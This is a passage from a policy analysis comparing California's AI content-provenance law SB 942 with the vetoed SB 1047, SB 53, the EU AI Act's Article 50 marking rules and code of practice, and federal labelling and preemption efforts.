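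Wiener had amended the bill to meet this concern. He told MLex (*Controversial California AI safety bill*, 2024) that developers would have to shut down only models still in their possession. They would also not be responsible for an open model once someone had altered it so much that it was effectively a different one.

Those changes reduced the problem but did not remove it. The final text still required developers to take reasonable care to prevent modified copies of their models from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so a cautious company might have decided not to publish its model.

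SB 942 also covers open models, through their licence terms. Newsom could argue that revoking a licence is a small burden compared with liability for a disaster caused by a stranger, and this is probably the most convincing difference between the two bills. But in his veto message he did not mention open source or developers' liability, and he called for "severe consequences for bad actors".

Wiener called the veto a "missed opportunity" and a setback for oversight of "massive corporations" whose decisions affect public safety. His criticism holds even if Newsom was right about the threshold, because a badly drawn threshold would have missed some dangerous models, but the veto left all of them without the bill's safety duties.

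### How SB 942 lost its opponents

The politics of the two bills also differed. Four groups signed the April letter against SB 942: TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), the Computer & Communications Industry Association and NetChoice. They wanted to wait for federal standards, and they objected to watermarking text and to a state registry. The same groups repeated most of this in a letter of 11 June, but called the duty to watermark text "nearly impossible" rather than "impossible".

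Some of their objections seem not to have applied to SB 942. In both letters, the groups opposed a duty on large platforms to detect content from other companies' AI, but the Senate committee's summary of the March version mentions no such duty. The April letter's subject line names Buffy Wicks as SB 942's author, so the groups may have reused a letter about her broader bill, AB 3211.

Becker gave up a good deal during the session:

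| | March 2024 version | Final 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Detection tool and marks cover it | Not covered |
| Visible label | On all AI-generated images, text and video | Only if the user chooses it |
| State registry | Providers register and may have to pay a fee | None |
| Licensees who remove marks | Provider ends access when it has "reason to believe" this | Provider has 96 hours to revoke the licence once it knows |

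On 24 August 2024 the four groups moved from opposition to neutrality. In their letter to Becker, TechNet and its partners credited the amendments and "delayed implementation", which gave companies until 2026 to comply. The bill still required the hidden mark, although the groups had asked in earlier letters for disclosure to consumers first and watermarks later.

CalChamber opposed SB 1047 to the end. Its *Artificial Intelligence* says that the amendments never resolved the group's concerns about liability, open source, shutdowns and cloud computing, and that the bill sought a guarantee that models would never cause certain harms. The second claim is an exaggeration, because the final text asked for "reasonable care", but the complaint about liability was serious. Fortune (2024) describes an intense lobbying campaign by the technology industry against a bill that would have set a national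 standard in practice.

By September, then, Newsom could sign SB 942 without a fight with the main industry groups, but not SB 1047. He openly wanted to protect the industry. "I want to maintain our dominance," he said at Dreamforce, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024).

Industry opposition cannot be the whole explanation, however. CalChamber's voting record (2024) shows that Newsom signed AB 2481, a bill on young people's use of social media, despite the organisation's opposition. The lobbying more likely mattered because it matched doubts he already had about the cost of SB 1047.

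### The floor votes

The legislature's votes followed a similar pattern. The Assembly figures come from the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024). The Senate figures come from LegiScan's *Votes* (2024) for SB 942 and BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) for SB 1047.

| Vote in 2024 | SB 942 | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Senate, 21 May | 32–1 | 32–1 |
| Assembly, 28 August | 73–0 | 48–16 |
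| Senate, final approval, 29 August | 34–2 or 35–2 | 30–9 |

LegiScan gives both figures for the last vote on SB 942.

The Senate passed both bills by the same margin on the same day in May. By August SB 942 had no opponents on the Assembly floor, while support for SB 1047 had weakened. All 48 Assembly members who voted for SB 1047 also voted for SB 942, but another 25 voted only for SB 942. One of the 25 was Jacqui Irwin, who favoured transparency duties for AI companies and wrote the training-data law AB 2013, but voted against SB 1047, the safety bill.

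Becker voted for SB 1047 in May, according to CalChamber's record. The Assembly amended the bill after that vote, so the vote is weak evidence of his view of the final text.

The Assembly vote also made the veto safer for Newsom. SB 1047 had won 48 votes there, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which is 54 votes in the 80-seat Assembly.

### What Newsom accepted in SB 53

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced a group of experts to study AI safeguards. Exactly a year later, on 29 September 2025, he signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener, which drew on the group's report. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) sets out the bill's main provisions and, unlike the release on SB 942, links to a signing message.

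SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models, the most capable general AI models, to publish a framework explaining how they apply national and international standards and industry best practice. It creates a channel for reporting critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, protects whistleblowers and lets the Attorney General seek civil penalties. It also revives SB 1047's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

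Newsom therefore accepted safety duties that fall mainly on large developers, despite his warning about smaller models. He also accepted a law about severe risks from frontier models before any catastrophe had occurred. The expert report gave him the kind of empirical study he had found missing in 2024, so on that point he kept to his stated reasons.

The summary of SB 53 from Newsom's office includes no shutdown requirement, annual outside audit, Board of Frontier Models or ban on releasing a dangerous model. Like SB 942, SB 53 mainly requires companies to disclose information and leaves them free to release their products. Wiener thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation", which suggests that the omissions partly reflect Newsom's preferences. They are weaker evidence that he would have vetoed any bill with just one of these provisions, because SB 1047 combined them all.

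## How SB 942 compares with EU rules and federal proposals

The European Union's AI Act, like SB 942, requires AI companies to mark what their systems produce. Article 50, the Act's transparency article, applies this duty to providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market. It also places a duty on deployers that publish the results, which SB 942 does not. Deployers use AI systems for professional purposes, as a newspaper, an advertising agency or a political party might.

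Parts of the AI Act also resemble other California laws. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, a requirement similar to AB 2013's. Developers of the most advanced models must also address large-scale risks, which is closer to SB 53.

### The duties in Article 50

The first duty, which has no counterpart in SB 942, requires providers of chatbots, voice assistants and similar systems to tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed user. The European Commission, the EU's executive, interprets that exception narrowly in its guidelines of 20 July 2026, which Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* (2026) summarises. A coding assistant for professional developers may qualify for the exception. Where the duty applies, a notice buried in the terms and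 conditions does not satisfy it. An AI agent must also disclose on whose behalf it is acting.

The second duty is the closest to SB 942. Providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format so that others can detect that the content is AI-generated or manipulated. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The duty does not cover standard editing, such as grammar checks and minor cropping. The guidelines also exempt source code and very short outputs, such as image captions.

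Deployers, who use AI professionally, must visibly or audibly disclose that a deepfake they make is artificial. The provider's hidden mark does not satisfy this duty. The guidelines do not require an intent to deceive, so the rule can cover a film studio that makes an actor look younger. For evidently artistic or satirical works, the disclosure must not spoil the audience's enjoyment.

Deployers must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The rule covers text about politics, health, finance and science, but not fiction or product descriptions. The label is not required if a competent person has reviewed the text, beyond a quick spell-check, and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A separate rule requires deployers to tell people when a system is being used to infer their emotions or sort them by biometric data.

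Under Article 50, a European political party that published a fake video of a candidate admitting to bribery would have to label it so that viewers knew from the start that it was fake. In California, a political committee that used the video in an advertisement would have a similar duty under AB 2355, but no duty under SB 942. The EU's labelling duty is aimed at professional use, so Article 50 does little about a private individual who posts the video from a personal account. SB 942 does little about this either.

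California could not simply copy the EU's deployer rules. *Kohls v. Bonta* shows that an American court may readily strike down a law that requires disclaimers on political satire. The EU's lighter treatment of satire reduces that problem, but a court would still have to consider whether the state may compel the speaker to add a label at all.

### What applied on 2 August 2026

SB 942 and Article 50 both began to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, however, gives providers of generative systems already on the market before that date until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty. The extension does not apply to new systems, the chatbot notice or deployers' labels.

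For four months, California's marking deadline was stricter than the EU's. An image generator launched in 2025 with more than a million monthly users had to mark its output for California in August but not yet for the EU. That difference has ended, and neither law requires companies to mark old files.

In the EU, the European Commission's AI Office supervises AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as those built into very large platforms and search engines, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). National authorities supervise most of the rest. The Commission acknowledges that national enforcement depends on member states designating those authorities and giving them enough resources, so a small image generator may be supervised more closely in one country than in another.

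### What the Code of Practice asks

Article 50 does not specify how to mark a file. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) provides that detail. Independent experts appointed by the AI Office wrote the code, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged it adequate. Companies choose whether to sign it.

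According to the code, no single marking method is good enough yet, so signatories add two layers to images, audio and video: digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Systems built into a physical product need only one layer if their output cannot leave the product.

Plain text cannot carry metadata, so the EU requires only a watermark, and only for text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. A text watermark typically works by slightly favouring some words over others in a pattern that software can detect. Paraphrasing can weaken that pattern. Signatories may restrict the detector to journalists, researchers, regulators and other verified experts, because its results could mislead the public. California's legislators left text out of SB 942 for much the same reason. The EU's watermarks will help some investigators but will rarely settle whether a student or a machine wrote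 an essay.

Signatories must offer a free detector for their own marks. They can publish a specification, release software or run an online service. The detector must show whether its result comes from metadata or a watermark, and the company must delete uploaded files immediately after the check. Companies with fewer than one million monthly users may charge for very heavy use if the service is expensive to run, but they may never charge groups such as fact-checkers and researchers.

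Under the code, marks should also withstand changes such as compression, screenshots, cropping, rotation, printing and scanning, and filming a screen with a camera, and signatories must test them. They must also test deliberate attacks, including attempts to copy a mark onto other content. This testing addresses the forged watermarks that worried the California Assembly's staff, but it does not ensure that a company can prevent forgery.

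The most useful part for the public may be a deadline of 2 February 2027. By then signatories must make their watermark detectors work together, so that a viewer doesn't have to try one company's tool after another. They can do so in several ways:

- a standard interface that passes a query to the right detector
- a public signpost in the file that identifies the detector to use
- a shared detector run by a group of companies
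- another method that works comparably well

This deadline comes from the code, although Paul, Weiss attributes it to the Digital Omnibus. A company that does not sign the code therefore has no fixed deadline, but Article 50 still requires its methods to be interoperable as far as feasible.

European Commission (2026) reports that about 190 organisations had signed the code of practice by the end of July 2026. The Commission lists 95 signatories to the providers' section, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Midjourney, whose images reportedly carried no detectable mark in August, is not listed. *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (European Commission, 2026) explains that organisations may lawfully decline to sign, but non-signatories have to show by other means that they comply and can expect more requests for information.

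### Did California shape the European code?

The three experts who led work on the providers' section, Kalina Bontcheva, Dino Pedreschi and Christian Riess, said SB 942 "played an instrumental role" in helping them define and negotiate the marking and detection rules. Their statement appears in a press release from the Office of Senator Josh Becker, which had an interest in presenting the bill favorably, but the experts knew the work firsthand.

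The code partly supports their account. It encourages providers to record the company's name, the system's name and the time of creation, and suggests including the model's version number. SB 942 requires nearly the same information. The code also encourages providers to offer users an optional visible label, which SB 942 required until SB 1000 removed that duty. Its exception on fees uses the same figure as SB 942, one million monthly users. Common industry standards could explain some of the overlap in data fields, but they are less likely to explain the shared user threshold.

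The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, three months before Newsom signed SB 942. California's law may have influenced how companies carry out the European duty, but it did not create that duty. Becker therefore overstated his bill's role when he told the television station KPIX, "This is now a global standard really because of my bill" (Maxwell, 2026, *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images*).

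### The two laws side by side

| | California law now | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Providers of generative AI open to the public in California; large platforms from 2027; device makers from 2028 | Providers of AI systems on the EU market; professional users |
| Text | No duty | Providers mark it; deployers label some public-interest text |
| Visible label | No duty | Deployers label deepfakes |
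| Free checking tool | The statute requires one | Article 50 requires detectable output; the code specifies a free tool |
| Start of marking | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 for new systems; 2 December 2026 for existing ones |
| Penalty | $5,000 per violation, with each day separate | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover |

The laws also set different standards for marks. California requires the mark to contain specific information, including a unique identifier. The EU code requires the metadata to state only whether AI generated or manipulated the content, and makes the company's name optional, but it also requires two layers of marking and extensive testing. A file could therefore meet the code and still lack information that California requires. California also accepts a single mark if it meets the statute's standards, so a file could comply there without meeting the code.

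California goes further than the EU in regulating platforms. From January 2027, it will require large social networks to let users inspect provenance data, whereas the EU code only encourages platforms that sign it to preserve such data. The EU relies more on people who publish deepfakes to label them, which works best when they intend to obey the law.

### What a breach could cost

SB 942 leaves open whether each unmarked file counts as a separate violation. If California counts only days, a company that leaves its images unmarked for 30 days would owe 30 × $5,000, or $150,000. If each file also counts and the company's system makes 1,000 images a day, it would owe $150 million for 30,000 violations.

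The EU's maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (lower for smaller companies). The 3% figure is higher when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. EU regulators can fine less than the maximum and must keep fines proportionate, whereas California's penalty is a fixed $5,000 per violation.

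Which law is harsher therefore depends on whether each file counts as a separate violation. If a dollar and a euro are treated as equal, California's penalty reaches the EU's €15 million after 3,000 violations. That takes more than eight years if violations are counted by day, but only three days for the company in the example if they are counted by image. A court might well hesitate to impose $150 million for a month of missing marks, but until a court rules, companies cannot safely assume that violations will be counted by day.

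The EU can also impose daily payments on a company that ignores the AI Office's orders. The Digital Omnibus caps them at 5% of average daily income or turnover. For the company with €10 billion a year, that would be about €1.4 million a day, compared with California's $5,000. These payments are meant to force a company to obey an order, so they would not begin with the first unmarked image.

### How many systems mark their images?

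In a 2025 study of watermarking under the AI Act, Bram Rijsbosch, Gijs van Dijck and Konrad Kollnig checked 50 widely used image generators for machine-readable marks and for visible labels on deepfakes. Only 38% had adequate machine-readable marking, and 18% had visible labels.

The study predates the marking duties in both places, so it measures voluntary marking rather than compliance. Its 38% figure is a share of systems. Because a few popular generators make a large share of the pictures people see, the share of images with marks could have been much higher or lower.

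Indicator's test found detection tools missing after SB 942's duties began, which suggests that binding duties did not immediately produce full compliance. Neither study covers the period since the EU's extension ended on 2 December.

### Labelling bills in Congress

The AI Labeling Act was one of two federal bills pending when Newsom signed SB 942. Senators Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, and John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had introduced it in 2023. It would have required developers to put a clear and conspicuous notice on AI-generated images, video and audio, and to include metadata recording the tool used and the time of creation. Chatbots would have had to identify themselves as AI. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, would have enforced the rules.

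The federal bill made the visible notice compulsory, so it would have given ordinary viewers more immediate information than SB 942. It would also have produced more of the "binary signal" that Becker later criticised.

Senators Maria Cantwell, Marsha Blackburn and Martin Heinrich introduced the COPIED Act in July 2024. It would have directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to develop standards for watermarks and provenance data. AI companies would have had to let users attach such data to content, whereas SB 942 requires a hidden mark whether or not the user wants one. The COPIED Act would also have restricted the removal of this data and, to protect artists and journalists, prohibited using marked work to train AI without the owner's consent.

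Both bills expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. The COPIED Act's sponsors reintroduced it that April. Neither bill, as first introduced, named SB 942, which was not yet law.

### Attempts to block state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state laws that regulate AI. The moratorium did not name SB 942 but would very probably have covered it, because SB 942 regulates the design of AI systems by requiring marking to be built into them. The bill would not have created a federal marking requirement in its place. A later Senate version tied the restriction to federal broadband money. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

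President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered onerous. The order singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination and did not name SB 942. But it also directed officials to look for state laws that compel AI companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and a critic could argue that SB 942 does this.

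An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Preemption requires an act of Congress or a valid agency rule that Congress has authorized. The order asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws, and asked the FTC for a policy statement on state laws that require changes to truthful AI output. SB 942 doesn't fit that last description well, because a hidden mark doesn't change the visible picture.

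The order also called for a federal law to preempt state AI rules. It asked officials to exempt certain subjects, including child safety and states' own purchases of AI, but did not list transparency marks among them. Such a law could therefore displace SB 942 without mentioning it. A law that preempted only conflicting state rules would leave more of California's act in place than one that preempted all state regulation of AI models.

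By autumn 2026 the Trump administration was emphasising voluntary commitments. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that AI executives met Trump in late September, while Newsom was deciding on that year's bills, and endorsed a plan that favours self-regulation over government oversight. Voluntary commitments do not preempt state statutes, so the plan left SB 942 in force.

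### One national standard or many state laws

The case for a national standard is stronger for marking AI-generated content than for many other AI rules. An image made in California can reach Texas in a second, and a mark is little use if software elsewhere cannot read it. Becker told KPIX that Washington state had already adopted similar legislation. If other states follow with different data fields, exemptions and deadlines, a small developer could spend more on legal advice than on adding the marks. In 2024, TechNet and its partners asked California to wait for federal standards.

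But companies can satisfy several laws with the same technology, provided the laws accept common standards. SB 1000 moved California toward such standards. The largest AI companies have also promised to meet the EU's more demanding technical code, so SB 942 probably adds only modestly to their costs. The cost argument is more convincing for a small American developer with no European customers, especially now that California has removed its user threshold.

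Becker replies that the federal government has not acted. He said in August 2026 that "in the absence of federal leadership" California was showing that innovation and consumer protection could "move forward together". This is a good argument against the 2025 moratorium, which would have suspended state duties without replacing them. It is a weaker argument against a federal marking law that would give viewers in every state protections equivalent to SB 942's.
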